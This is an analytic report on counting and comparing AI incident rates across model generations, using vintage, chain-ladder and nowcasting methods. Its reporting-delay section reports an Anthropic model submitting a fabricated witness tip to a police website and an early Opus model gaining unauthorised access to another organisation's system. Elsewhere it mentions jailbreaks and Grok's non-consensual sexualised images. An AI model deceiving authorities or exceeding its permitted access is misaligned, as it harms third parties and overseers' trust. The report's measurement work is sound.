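The important change to the chatbot Grok was outside the model. Users of X's mobile app could edit posted images with Grok by April 2025, according to Roboin's *X (Twitter) adds a button to edit other people’s images with Grok* (2025). In December, X added an edit button to its website. PetaPixel's *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission* (2025) reports that Elon Musk advertised the feature on 25 December and that it worked on anyone's pictures without notifying the person shown. Complaints about sexualised images of women and children soon followed, according to Fatimah's *Grok under fire for sexualizing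 women and children's images* (2026).

In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report that Grok posted 311,762 images on X in the nine days before 31 December and more than 4.4 million in the next nine, a fourteenfold increase. They estimate that at least 41% of the later images were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated 65%, but it included men and children and counted swimwear as sexualised. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found people in minimal attire in 53% of about 20,000 images.

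Roboin and PetaPixel describe a new button, not a new model. Grouping by snapshot could therefore put images from before and after the surge in the same cohort without showing the cause. Grouping by configuration would start a new cohort with the button. But the button seems to have been only part of the cause, because it was already available for several of the quieter nine days. According to Conger and colleagues, interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. The configuration may have stayed the same that day while users' requests changed. The estimates also can't show how far the share of sexualised images rose, because they come from the weeks around the surge and use different definitions.

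X restricted image generation to paying users on 8 or 9 January (reports differ on the exact date). Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research* reports that X announced on 14 January that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. These restrictions did not cover Grok's own app and website, so at least two configurations were in use at once.

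In *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) used a vision-language model and human checks to measure what remained on X between 19 February and 27 March. About 3% of some 50,000 conversations in which Grok made an image had produced sexualised images of real people without consent. This figure is not comparable with January's 41% to 65%, because the earlier studies counted broadly sexual images, whereas this one counted conversations with an explicit request that Grok fulfilled.

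The estimate also omits 1,436 conversations whose images could not be retrieved, perhaps because users or X had deleted them. If all of them were abusive, the share would be 5.7%. That is an extreme assumption, but deleted images may well have been abusive more often than the rest.

### When to start a new cohort

Both cases suggest starting a new cohort whenever a change to the weights, system prompt, safeguards, tools or access could plausibly affect the kind of incident being counted. For example, a new edit button would start a new cohort for counts of sexualised images but not for counts of wrong medical advice. Smaller changes can go into a dated log like the one card lenders keep.

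A developer should settle these rules before release so that it cannot close a cohort just before a bad month, or merge a bad update with a good one after seeing the results. The rules should not depend on the developer's impression of how large a change is. OpenAI expected the April update to be "fairly subtle" and did not announce it proactively, but later concluded that there is no such thing as a small launch.

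When generations are defined narrowly, a configuration that lasts four days may have too few incidents to judge. The practical solution is to record the full configuration and combine groups later if necessary, because analysts cannot separate configurations if the logs contain only the family name.

### How an old model leaves service

A developer can remove most of a model's users in a day, whereas the loans in a vintage disappear one at a time as borrowers repay or default. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but users protested, and within days it restored the model for paying customers. By 29 January 2026, only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, according to OpenAI (2026). *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts that at about 100,000 people. OpenAI removed the model from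 ChatGPT on 13 February but kept it in the API, which other companies' software uses to access its models.

Those last users were atypical. Many had stayed because they liked the model's warmth, and some described an emotional bond with it. A rise in GPT-4o's incident rate during these months could have come from the people who remained, even if the model had not changed.

Default settings also change exposure quickly. GPT-5 switched automatically between fast answers and slower reasoning, so users no longer had to select a reasoning model. After the launch, the share of users who used a reasoning model on a given day rose from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers, according to Altman's figures quoted by Willison (2025).

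Business customers moved much more slowly. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* found that GPT-4o was still the most common model in its customers' request records for March 2026, the month after it left ChatGPT. An undated dashboard from Portkey, a company that routes requests to AI models, includes a snapshot from March 2026 and shows a similar pattern for OpenAI's models.

| Name in the request | Requests (millions) |
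|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 1,160 |
| gpt-4.1 | 1,040 |
| gpt-5-mini | 657 |
| gpt-4o | 483 |
| gpt-5.2 | 193 |
| gpt-5.4 | 126 |
| gpt-4.1, dated snapshot | 66 |
| gpt-4o, dated snapshot | 59 |

The small version of GPT-4o, from 2024, received about nine times as many requests as GPT-5.4. The exact shares are doubtful because the dashboard's percentages add up to about 108%, which suggests it counts some requests twice. The ranking of the models is more credible, at least for Portkey's customers.

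The dashboard also shows that few customers specify a snapshot. Plain "gpt-4o" received about eight requests for every request to its dated snapshot, and for GPT-4.1 the ratio was about sixteen to one. An undated name may refer to different weights at different times. OpenAI's release notes from March 2025, for example, describe new weights released under the existing name "chatgpt-4o-latest". To assign such requests to a snapshot, the analyst needs the provider's record of which weights the name referred to on that day.

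A model can remain in service for years even if most people who try it soon leave. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) follows accounts on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, from their first use of a model. About 5% were still using that model in the twelfth week or later (5.4% for closed models and 4.8% for open-weight ones). But Li and colleagues found that older versions kept substantial traffic after newer ones appeared. They suggest that companies are reluctant to replace a version they have already tested in their own software.

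### Models that nobody can count or withdraw

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of use on OpenRouter and found that open-weight models accounted for about a third by late 2025. This share excludes models that people run on their own computers, so the smallest and cheapest ones are largely missing, as *The Misunderstood Small Model Market* points out. Download figures are a poor substitute. According to *The ATOM Report* (2026), raw totals mostly reflect initial downloads of small models, and the number of conversations that follow a download can range from none to a million.

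In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) searched directly for self-hosted models, which developers cannot recall. Ollama is a program for running open-weight models, and its users sometimes leave it open to the internet by accident. For a year from February 2025, the researchers scanned the internet's IPv4 addresses daily for these exposed installations. The number visible grew from 10,473 to 16,059. Some long-established models, including Llama 3 and Mistral, appeared on 360 of the 362 days with data.

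The study also shows a mix effect. In seven months, the share of installations running a version of Ollama with a certain security flaw fell from 55% to 24%, mostly because old installations disappeared and new ones arrived with newer software. When Xu and colleagues followed individual addresses for five such flaws, at most 2.9% of those with an outdated version had upgraded by the end of the study, though this method would miss owners who upgraded and changed address at the same time. The scans count installations but don't measure how much people use them.

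### Which unit of use?

Even a developer with complete logs has to choose a unit for measuring exposure, and that choice can determine which model looks safer. In a hypothetical example, model F is an older chatbot whose conversations last three minutes, and model G is a newer agent that works alone for half an hour at a time.

| | F | G |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 200 | 100 |
| Users | 2 million | 0.5 million |
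| Conversations or agent runs | 10 million | 2 million |
| Tokens | 20 billion | 100 billion |
| Hours of operation | 0.5 million | 1 million |
| Incidents per million users | 100 | 200 |
| Incidents per million conversations or runs | 20 | 50 |
| Incidents per billion tokens | 10 | 1 |
| Incidents per million hours | 400 | 100 |

G has a higher incident rate than F per user and per run, but a lower one per token and per hour. All four comparisons are correct, though a customer choosing between the models might prefer to compare incidents per completed job. G causes half as many incidents per job as F if one run of G replaces five conversations with F, but slightly more if it replaces only two.

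Each unit of usage has a weakness. User numbers, as in the usage index by Trout and colleagues, don't show how heavily each person uses a model, and Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* finds only limited evidence on this. Longer reasoning inflates token counts. Counting conversations or agent runs treats one that lasts a minute the same as one that lasts a day. Hours of autonomous work suit long-running agents, but a faster model takes more actions per hour.

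In real data, developers rank differently depending on how use is measured. Anthropic's models led in spending on the software company Vercel's platform in April 2026, while Google's led in number of tokens, according to Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index*. If both developers' models had caused the same number of incidents there, Anthropic would have had the lower rate per dollar and Google the lower rate per token.

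The best unit is usually the one closest to the opportunity for harm, such as agent runs with permission to delete data for deleted databases, or requests to edit pictures of people for sexualised images. In Fontana and colleagues' sample, only about 51,000 of 2 million Grok conversations contained a generated image. Their result of 3% would be 0.07% if divided by all conversations, and would fall further if more people used Grok to check facts. A developer should choose the main unit before seeing the results and publish at least one other, so that readers can check whether the ranking depends on the choice of unit.

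### Incidents without a version

Public reports often identify only the product, not the model version. The summary in the OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) mentions Grok, xAI and X, but no model version. The date of an incident can rule out models released later, but it is less useful when several versions are running at once. A report of a flattering answer from "ChatGPT" on 29 April 2025 could concern either of the two versions of GPT-4o running that day, unless the report also specifies whether the user was a paying customer.

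Incidents that can't be traced to a single generation belong in a separate row labelled "unknown". Leaving them out makes every generation look safer than it was, and assigning them all to the current default model makes that model look worse. A ranking of generations is reliable only if the unknown incidents are too few to reverse it. Suppose an older and a newer generation each have 10 million sessions, with 50 incidents known to come from the older one, 30 from the newer one and 40 that could be from either. The newer generation's rate is then between 3 and 7 per million, and the older one's is between 5 and 9. If all the unknown incidents came from the newer generation, its rate would be higher than the older one's. With only 15 unknown incidents, the newer generation's rate would be lower however they were divided.

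An analyst can also divide the unknown incidents in proportion to the known ones, which gives 7.5 per million for the older generation and 4.5 for the newer. This assumes that reports are equally likely to name the version for either generation. Reports about a much-discussed new release may name it more often than reports about an old default do, so the range should appear alongside the estimate.

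### Estimating use from outside

In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to use public records to calculate incident rates for self-driving vehicles and deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio of people). They measured use of self-driving vehicles by official mileage, but had to invent a measure for deepfakes.

The vehicle study covers 75 cases in the AI Incident Database from July 2014 to February 2025. Between December 2020 and November 2024, when California's figures for autonomous miles were available, the monthly number of incidents was essentially flat while mileage grew. The rate fell by 0.023 incidents per million miles each month, or about 1.1 over four years. That is large compared with the average rate of 1.67, but the trend is not statistically significant (p = 0.274). If there were no real trend, one at least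 this strong would appear by chance about 27% of the time. Another model, in the appendix, shows a steep and significant decline, so the strength of the result depends on the method. The average rate is probably too high, because the incidents come from several places and the miles only from California.

Abraham and colleagues then compared the database with the collision reports that companies testing autonomous vehicles must file in California. From January 2019 to February 2025, the database had 0 to 4 incidents a month, while the California reports had up to 22 collisions a month. The two series were barely correlated (r = 0.123). The researchers also sorted the months of each series into six phases, such as "rapid expansion" and "endemic and mitigated". The phases matched in 15.3% of months, against 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and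 1 for a perfect match, was 0.062.

The official reports, broken down by company, show the operator Cruise's collisions falling from six to eight a month to almost none after it suspended operations in October 2023. The drop reflects a change in exposure, because the cars were parked, and is not evidence about the safety of Cruise's software.

Abraham and colleagues argue that experts can still learn from the database by reading the reports and identifying when companies entered or left the market. But their reading assumes that safety seldom gets worse, because companies have a financial interest in preventing that. This assumption may be reasonable for estimating how widely the cars are deployed, but researchers who make it can't find out whether a new generation is worse than the last, because they have already assumed that it probably isn't.

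The researchers collected 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. As a proxy for use, they took the stars, a kind of bookmark, that users of the code-sharing site GitHub had given to eight deepfake programs. A star's weight in the index halves every 24 months to reflect ageing software, so after four years it counts for a quarter of its original value. The researchers also tried a half-life of six months, with which a star would count for 1/256 after four years.

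The researchers fitted a statistical model that adjusts incidents for this index and for Google searches about deepfakes. In their main analysis, the adjusted level rose in March 2022 and stayed higher for the remaining 43 months. A lasting rise also appeared with half-lives of 6 and 12 months, but its date moved by several months between analyses, so the evidence for a rise is stronger than the evidence for when it began.

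A single half-life describes how software ages only crudely, as GPT-4o's retirement shows. By early 2026 the model had almost no users left in ChatGPT but was still the most common model among Datadog's customers. Stars also measure interest in a program rather than how many images people make with it. A surge like the one on X would add incidents but no stars, because Grok is not one of the eight programs.

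The weakness of the proxy matters most at the end of the series. Deepfake incidents averaged 13.2 a month from February to September 2025, the highest level in the data, but the adjusted risk was back near its long-run average because the index had grown so much. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether deepfakes had become less risky to the public or the index had grown faster than the number of incidents.

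## How do late reports distort the newest generation's record?

The count of incidents is least complete for the newest model. People often discover a failure weeks or months after it happens, and may take even longer to report it. The *reporting delay* is the time between an incident and its appearance in the record. Most reports about an old model have already arrived, but many about a new one have not, so a comparison that ignores the delay will usually favour the latest release.

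### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 used a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders to submit a made-up witness statement about "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene. Anthropic discovered this on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The public learned of such cases on 9 October from Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026).

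An incident like this has four dates: when it happened, when someone detected it, when someone reported it, and when it entered a database. In this case, detection took 72 days and publication another 11. The AI Incident Database's *Police departments* page lists the case under 18 July, although its editors could hardly have added it before October.

The police had the tip in their website's records, but Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that it was marked as spam and never reached investigators. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts or submit anything destructive, but had not prohibited submitting forms. A monitor that looked only for broken instructions might therefore have missed the tip. If Anthropic had not found it, the tip would probably not be in any record of AI incidents today.

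The incident happened in Anthropic's internal testing, where the model's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. It therefore belongs in a rate per test run. Adding it to a rate per customer conversation would mix two kinds of exposure.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Haiku 4.5 dates from October 2025, so the model was about nine months old when it sent the tip and about a year old when the public found out. A vintage curve should show the incident at nine months. Using the report date instead would make the failure seem to have happened later than it did.

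Other delays are longer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026) describes how an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to another organisation's system in January. Anthropic's first search, which began in July, missed the case because it left out some transcripts.

Databases can take months more to add an incident. Incident 1479, listed on the AI Incident Database's *St. Petersburg Police Department* page, is dated 7 October 2025 and involves a Florida woman who used a ChatGPT image of a nonexistent man in false reports of burglary and sexual battery. Atherton (2026) writes in *AI Incident Roundup* that the database added incidents 1471 to 1618 between May and July 2026, so this one took nearly seven months or longer to appear. A surge in new entries may only mean that the editors have caught up with a backlog.

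### Two opposite errors

In an invented example, model J replaces model H at the start of the second quarter, and model K replaces J at the start of the fourth. The table shows how many of each quarter's incidents had been recorded three, six and nine months after the quarter began. No reports arrive after nine months, and it is now the end of the fourth quarter.

| Quarter of the incidents | Model | Sessions (millions) | Reports after 3 months | After 6 months | After 9 months |
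|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | H | 10 | 30 | 64 | 80 |
| Second | J | 10 | 18 | 36 | 45 |
| Third | J | 11 | 22 | 40 | – |
| Fourth | K | 10 | 20 | – | – |

Insurers call this kind of table a *development triangle*, after its usual shape. It resembles a lender's vintage table, except that all the incidents in each row have happened by the end of the first three months, and only reports of them can arrive later.

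Of the 47 reports that arrive in the fourth quarter, 20 are about K and 27 are about incidents that J caused in the previous two quarters. K handled all 10 million of the fourth quarter's sessions, so counting by report date gives it a rate of 4.7 incidents per million sessions. Even if K had caused no incidents, J's 27 would have given it a rate of 2.7. Naming the model in every report would attribute those 27 incidents to J, but J had no sessions in the fourth quarter to divide them by.

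Counting by incident date avoids this error but introduces the opposite one, making the newest generation look safer than it is because some of its incidents have not been reported yet. K is slightly worse than J when their records are compared at the same age, as lenders compare loans issued in different periods. After three months, K has 20 reported incidents and J's second-quarter record had 18, each on 10 million sessions. J's second-quarter record is now complete at 45 incidents, or 4.5 per million sessions, so comparing it with K's current 2.0 per million makes K's rate look less than half of J's.

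The choice of date affects real data too. Abraham and colleagues found that self-driving vehicle incidents rose by about 44% every 37 months when they counted by incident date, but fell when they counted by report date. The date may not be the only reason for the difference, because their report-date analysis seems to have counted news reports. There were 565 reports for only 75 incidents, so one much-discussed crash could count many times. The rise is also uncertain, because a straight-line fit to the incident-date counts showed no clear trend (p = 0.775).

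### The chain ladder

Comparing models at the same age doesn't show how many incidents have happened, because some haven't been reported yet. Insurers usually estimate their "incurred but not reported" claims with the *chain ladder*, which uses the growth of older rows in a table of claims to complete the younger ones.

The analyst begins with the step from three to six months, using only the rows that have both figures. The total for the first three rows grew from 70 reports (30 + 18 + 22) to 140 (64 + 36 + 40), a growth factor of 2.0. Only the first two rows have figures for both six and nine months, and their total grew from 100 reports to 125, a factor of 1.25.

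Multiplying the two factors gives 2.5, so a record that is three months old will on average grow to two and a half times its size. In other words, only 40% of reports arrive within three months. The projection for K is then

20 × 2.0 × 1.25 = 50 incidents

and its corrected rate is 5.0 per million. J's third quarter needs only the second factor, which takes it from 40 reports to 50, or 4.5 per million on 11 million sessions. The correction reverses the ranking. K looked less than half as risky as J in the raw figures, but its estimated rate is now about a tenth higher.

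This is good evidence that K's apparent improvement wasn't real, but weak evidence that K is worse. Multiplying the reports by 2.5 also multiplies the effect of chance. With 15 reports instead of 20, the corrected rate would have been 3.75, and with 25 it would have been 6.25. The result also depends on the 40% figure. If more than 44% of K's reports had arrived, its corrected rate would be below J's 4.5.

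The assumption that no reports arrive after nine months also matters. If a real triangle ends before the last reports come in, the analyst has to add a *tail factor* for the growth beyond its last column. The analyst cannot estimate this factor from the triangle's data and has to rely on older records or judgment.

### When a model is only weeks old

The chain ladder gives unreliable projections when very few reports have arrived. Suppose K has been in use for a month, with 2 million sessions, and only 5% of reports usually arrive by then. Each report therefore counts as 20 incidents. If there are no reports yet, the projection is zero, however dangerous the model is.

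Two actuaries, Ronald Bornhuetter and Ronald Ferguson, published a more stable method in 1972. It starts from an expected rate, chosen before looking at the new reports, and uses it only for the incidents that nobody has reported yet:

estimated incidents = reports so far + (1 − share already reported) × exposure × expected rate

At J's rate of 4.5 incidents per million sessions, the analyst expects 9 incidents from 2 million sessions. If 95% of these are still unreported, the analyst adds 8.55 to the number already reported.

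| Reports so far | Chain ladder, incidents per million | Bornhuetter–Ferguson, incidents per million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.3 |
| 1 | 10 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 30 | 5.8 |

A single report moves the chain-ladder estimate from 0 to 10, but the Bornhuetter–Ferguson estimate only from 4.3 to 4.8. The Bornhuetter–Ferguson estimate is in effect an average of the chain-ladder estimate and the expected rate, with the chain-ladder estimate weighted by the share of reports that have arrived. The expected rate therefore gets less weight as reports arrive, and none once they are all in.

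This stability makes the method less useful for comparing generations. At one month, 95% of the weight is on the assumption that K is like J, which is what the comparison is supposed to test. A result of 4.3 after a month without reports is therefore no evidence that K is slightly safer than J. The method is more useful for planning, such as deciding how many investigators a company will need. A company that publishes such an estimate should state the expected rate it used, because if it assumed a large improvement, the first month's estimate will show one.

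### Nowcasting

Health agencies face the same problem when they count new cases during an epidemic, because test results and doctors' reports take days or weeks to arrive. During the Covid-19 pandemic, charts of deaths by date of death often seemed to show a recent fall because the latest deaths were not yet in the data.

*Nowcasting* estimates how many cases have occurred so far, including those not yet reported. The analyst uses past cases to work out what share of reports arrives within one day, two days and so on, then divides each recent day's count by the share expected by now. If 50 people who fell ill on Monday are in the record and 25% of reports normally arrive by this stage, the estimate for Monday is 200. This is the chain ladder method with days instead of quarters. Modern versions usually add a statistical model that smooths the daily figures and gives a range of uncertainty.

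Analysts must estimate reporting delays from cases old enough for late reports to have arrived. If a model came out 60 days ago, its record can't contain a delay longer than 60 days, because those reports haven't arrived yet. An analyst who used only that model's cases would conclude that reports arrive quickly and that the record is almost complete.

Abraham and colleagues applied nowcasting to AI incidents. Reporting delays averaged 170 days for vehicle incidents, while the median delay for deepfake incidents since 2021 was one day. They corrected the last six months of the vehicle series and the last four months of the deepfake series, periods meant to cover 95% of the delays. But their fitted delay curve for vehicles implies that about 18% of reports take more than six months, so the vehicle correction may not go back far enough.

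The vehicle delays may also be too long, because Abraham and colleagues seem to have measured them for all news reports, including later coverage of the same crash. Only the time to the first report matters for a nowcast of incidents, since a crash is in the record from then on.

Their latest result depends heavily on the correction. They classify self-driving vehicles as being in "rapid expansion" based on a corrected count of four incidents in February 2025, the last month in the data. The last month is always the least complete, so an error in the estimated reporting delay distorts its count the most.

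### When the delays change

All these methods assume that future reports will be about as late as past ones. Comparing quarters in the triangle is a way to check this. Between three and six months, the count grew by a factor of 2.13 for first-quarter incidents, 2.0 for second-quarter incidents and 1.82 for third-quarter incidents, so reports may be arriving faster. If K's record grows by the latest factor instead of the average, its corrected rate is about 4.5, the same as J's. If the factor keeps falling, K's rate will be lower than J's.

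Another check is to apply the method to an earlier date and compare its estimate with the later count. At the end of the third quarter, only the first two rows had reached six months, and their combined total had grown from 48 reports at three months to 100 at six. That factor of 2.08 would have turned the third quarter's 22 reports into about 46 at six months. The actual number was 40, so the chain ladder would have overestimated it by 15%. To run this test on real data, the analyst needs to know what the record contained on earlier dates, and that information is missing from a database that stores only incident dates.

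New monitoring can shorten reporting delays. Suppose a developer introduces an automatic scan together with K and now finds in days what users used to report after months. K's first three months will then look worse than J's did, and multiplying K's count by the old factor of 2.5 will make the error larger. The scan may also find incidents that no user would have reported. Correcting for delays can't fix this, because J's record will never include such incidents unless the developer also scans its old logs.

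A retrospective search like that adds old incidents to the record all at once. After finding the January case, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found no further cases of similar or worse severity. If it had found dozens, older models' incident counts would have jumped in a single month, and a chain ladder would have treated the jump as normal growth from late reports. It would then have projected the same growth for the newest model, even if the search had already covered that model.

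In a triangle, such a jump appears along a diagonal, because it affects rows of different ages on the same calendar date. The analyst can limit the distortion by recording how each incident was found, then building separate triangles for user reports and automatic flags and leaving incidents from a one-off search out of the growth factors. Those incidents still count in each generation's total, as long as the search covered all generations equally well.

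Abraham and colleagues leave the study of reporting delays that change over time to future work, but mention new editorial practices and regulation as possible causes of such changes. A legal deadline can make delays much easier to handle. Companies testing self-driving cars in California have ten days to report a collision, so the record of collisions from three months ago should be nearly complete if they comply.

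### Deaths and lawsuits

Lawsuits over deaths are among the slowest reports, and they are often the first public sign that a particular model may have been involved. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents blamed GPT-4o in their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed on 26 August. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 less than three weeks before the filing, so a count by filing date could have attributed the death to GPT-5, which had not been released when he died.

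Other cases took about as long or longer. On 5 August 2025, police in Greenwich, Connecticut, found Stein-Erik Soelberg and his mother dead in a murder-suicide (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1204*). ChatGPT had allegedly reinforced his delusions, and his mother's estate sued OpenAI in December, four months after the deaths. Megan Garcia sued the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI in October 2024, almost eight months after her son Sewell Setzer died (*Garcia v. Character Technologies*). These suits make allegations and do not establish that a chatbot caused a death.

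None of the three suits came within three months of the death. The absence of such lawsuits after a new model's first quarter therefore doesn't show that it is safe, since a dangerous model would probably have none either. The chain ladder can't correct for this, because zero multiplied by any factor is still zero. California generally gives families two years to sue for wrongful death, so the record for August 2025 will stay open until at least August 2027.

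Lawsuits also tend to come in groups. On 6 November 2025, lawyers filed seven suits against OpenAI in California, four of them over suicides. One well-publicised case can lead other families to look at old conversations and contact a lawyer, so the record's growth depends partly on publicity. An analyst should enter each death under the date it happened and the model the person was using, and use the filing date only to measure the delay.

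Even a perfect correction for delay covers only the incidents that someone will eventually report. Abraham and colleagues tested whether late reporting explained the poor match between the AI Incident Database and California's official collision reports. They shifted one series against the other by up to six months in each direction. The correlation was highest when the database lagged by two months, but it was still only 0.199 and not statistically significant. Most of the mismatch must have other causes, such as minor collisions that no journalist wrote about.

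## Why does a generation's rate change with age, and can age be separated from other causes?

Even after all late reports are counted, a model's incident rate can rise or fall while the model is in service. Lenders call this pattern in loans seasoning, and they have decades of records showing its usual course. AI developers have much shorter records, and the causes differ from those for loans, such as a borrower losing a job. A model snapshot's weights don't change, so with the same input and settings it is as likely to fail after a year as it was at release. Seasoning in AI must therefore come from the people who use the model and from its surroundings.

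### What changes around a fixed model

Several things can raise the rate as a model ages. Users tend to trust a tool more once it has worked well for them, so someone who lets an agent draft emails in the first month may let it send them in the third. Customers connect the model to more tools, so a mistake that once produced a wrong sentence can now delete a file. Attackers find and share *jailbreaks*, prompts that get around a model's safeguards. The model's knowledge also goes out of date, so advice on visa rules that was correct one year may be wrong the next.

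Other changes lower the rate. Users learn which jobs the model does badly and stop giving it those jobs, while developers block known jailbreaks or rewrite the system prompt. But safeguards don't always become stricter. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced a model whose safeguards redirected queries on some topics to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. They did this in under 5% of sessions on average, but some of the redirected requests were harmless, and the company planned to reduce these false alarms. By September, according to Anthropic, the safeguards on the successor, Fable 5.1, caused fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch. If a developer relaxes the safeguards on a model already in service, the model will answer some borderline requests that the safeguards used to keep from it, and its incident rate may rise.

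How much of the change in a generation's incident rate counts as ageing depends on how the analyst defines a generation. If every relevant change to the safeguards starts a new cohort, ageing covers only changes in users, attackers and the customers' own tools. A single curve for the whole model family also includes the effects of safeguard changes. Late reports can also look like ageing if the analyst doesn't correct for them.

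### Who stays with an old model

A model's rate can also change because some of its users leave. Suppose a successor is released when an old model is handling 100 million sessions a month. People chatting with the old model account for 80 million of those sessions, with 5 incidents per million sessions, and companies running it as an agent account for the other 20 million, with 30 per million.

| | Chat sessions (millions) | Agent sessions (millions) | Incidents | Incidents per million |
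|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the successor | 80 | 20 | 1,000 | 10.0 |
| If mostly agent users leave | 60 | 5 | 450 | 6.9 |
| If mostly chat users leave | 20 | 20 | 700 | 17.5 |

The old model's rate falls by almost a third in one case and rises by three quarters in the other, even though its safety for each kind of user does not change. Both cases are realistic. Companies with demanding jobs may want the most capable agent immediately, or they may stay with a version they have already tested, as GPT-4o's long availability in the API suggests.

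Separate rates for chat and agents would solve the problem in this example, but some differences between users don't appear in any log, such as how carefully they check the output. Statisticians call such hidden differences in risk *frailty*. Frailty can make a group's rate fall or rise merely because of who leaves, as Haughwout and colleagues suspected for mortgages. *Modelling time and vintage variability in retail credit portfolios* (Forster and Sudjianto, 2013) describes such a fall among older credit card accounts. *Incorporating lifecycle and environment in loan-level forecasts and stress tests* (Breeden, 2016) attributes a rise in car loan defaults near the end of the term partly to the same process.

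Loan records give little guidance on whether an AI generation's incident rate will mostly rise or fall with age. A borrower who defaults leaves the group, but a person whose chatbot gave a bad answer may well keep using it. The direction for AI therefore depends mostly on why people switch models.

### Recalls of medical devices

Medical devices that use AI provide some evidence on ageing, because each has a date on which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed its sale. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 such devices with the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Sixty of the devices accounted for 182 recalls, most of them over diagnostic or measurement errors. Of these recalls, 79 (43.4%) came within 12 months of clearance, about double the rate reported for all devices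 cleared by the same route.

That percentage overstates how early the problems appear, since a device cleared in 2024 could not yet have had a late recall. Lee and colleagues also calculated the share of devices that remain free of recalls up to a given age, with a method that allows for devices too young to have reached it. From their figures one can work out the yearly risk of a first recall among the devices that had not yet had one:

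| Time since clearance | Still without a recall at the end | Risk of a first recall, per year |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 96.6% | 3.4% |
| Second and third years | 93.5% | about 1.6% |
| Fourth and fifth years | 91.8% | about 0.9% |

The risk seems to fall by almost three quarters, but ageing may not be the reason. The last row includes only devices cleared before late 2021, while the first row also includes the newest ones. If recent devices are worse than older ones, the table would show the same decline even if no device became safer with age. Frailty could also contribute, because the devices most prone to recalls leave the calculation after their first recall.

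The typical recall came somewhat later in a more recent study. Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices until August 2024. Manufacturers recalled 43 of them, half within 458 days of authorisation and a quarter after more than 1,092 days. These times are probably also too short, because they include only devices recalled before the study ended.

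Lee and colleagues found that devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, which suggests that some early recalls involved faults that a trial could have caught. A language model released after hurried testing might similarly have a cluster of incidents soon after release.

The decline after the first year applies less well to language models. A recall is a company's decision about a product, and the study doesn't divide recalls by how often doctors used the device. It also leaves out software updates that nobody labelled as recalls, and AI developers fix most problems through such updates. Users also keep finding new uses for a language model, whereas a device that reads one kind of scan does the same job for years.

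### Flaws in ageing software

Research on software security covers longer periods, and a released program, like a model's weights, doesn't wear out. *Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) tracked when people found the security flaws already present in the May 1998 version of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put security first. Reports fell from 58 in the first half of the 7.5-year study period to 28 in the second. The decline was slow, and half of the reported flaws took at least 2.6 years to be found. The decline was also uneven. When the flaws are grouped by the release in which developers repaired them, the counts for the first seven years are roughly 16, 11, 24, 7, 14, 4 and 10.

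Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, could not rule out that people find flaws in a given program at a constant rate for years, rather than a declining one. Ozment and Schechter point out that his database didn't reliably record when a flaw had entered the code. Later evidence also supports a decline. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years and added nine years of the web browser Firefox. Both programs became more secure with time, but newer developers did not necessarily write more secure code. The AI equivalent would be that each model becomes safer with age, but new models are no safer at release than earlier ones were.

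Shortly after a release, the pattern may be the opposite. In *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010) examined 700 releases of 38 popular programs. In 431 of them (62%), the time from release to the first publicly known exploitable flaw was longer than the time from that flaw to the next. A constant rate of discovery would produce this result in about half of releases. The median wait for the first flaw was 110 days, and the median ratio of the first interval to the second was 1.54. They call this early calm a *honeymoon* and think it ends when attackers become familiar with the program.

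Their explanation fits another of their findings, that 77% of these first flaws also affected earlier versions and so cannot have been easy to find. But some releases were open from their first day to a flaw that was already public. Including these releases lowers the median wait to 83 days and the ratio to 1.0, which means the typical release had no honeymoon.

Together, the studies suggest that discoveries may speed up for some months after a release and slow down over the following years. The early speedup seems more likely to apply to language models, because attackers also need time to learn how a new model behaves. How long they need will depend on how many of its predecessor's jailbreaks still work. The later decline is less certain to apply, because programmers can usually repair a software flaw for good, leaving fewer to find, whereas blocking one wording of a jailbreak may leave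 many others open.

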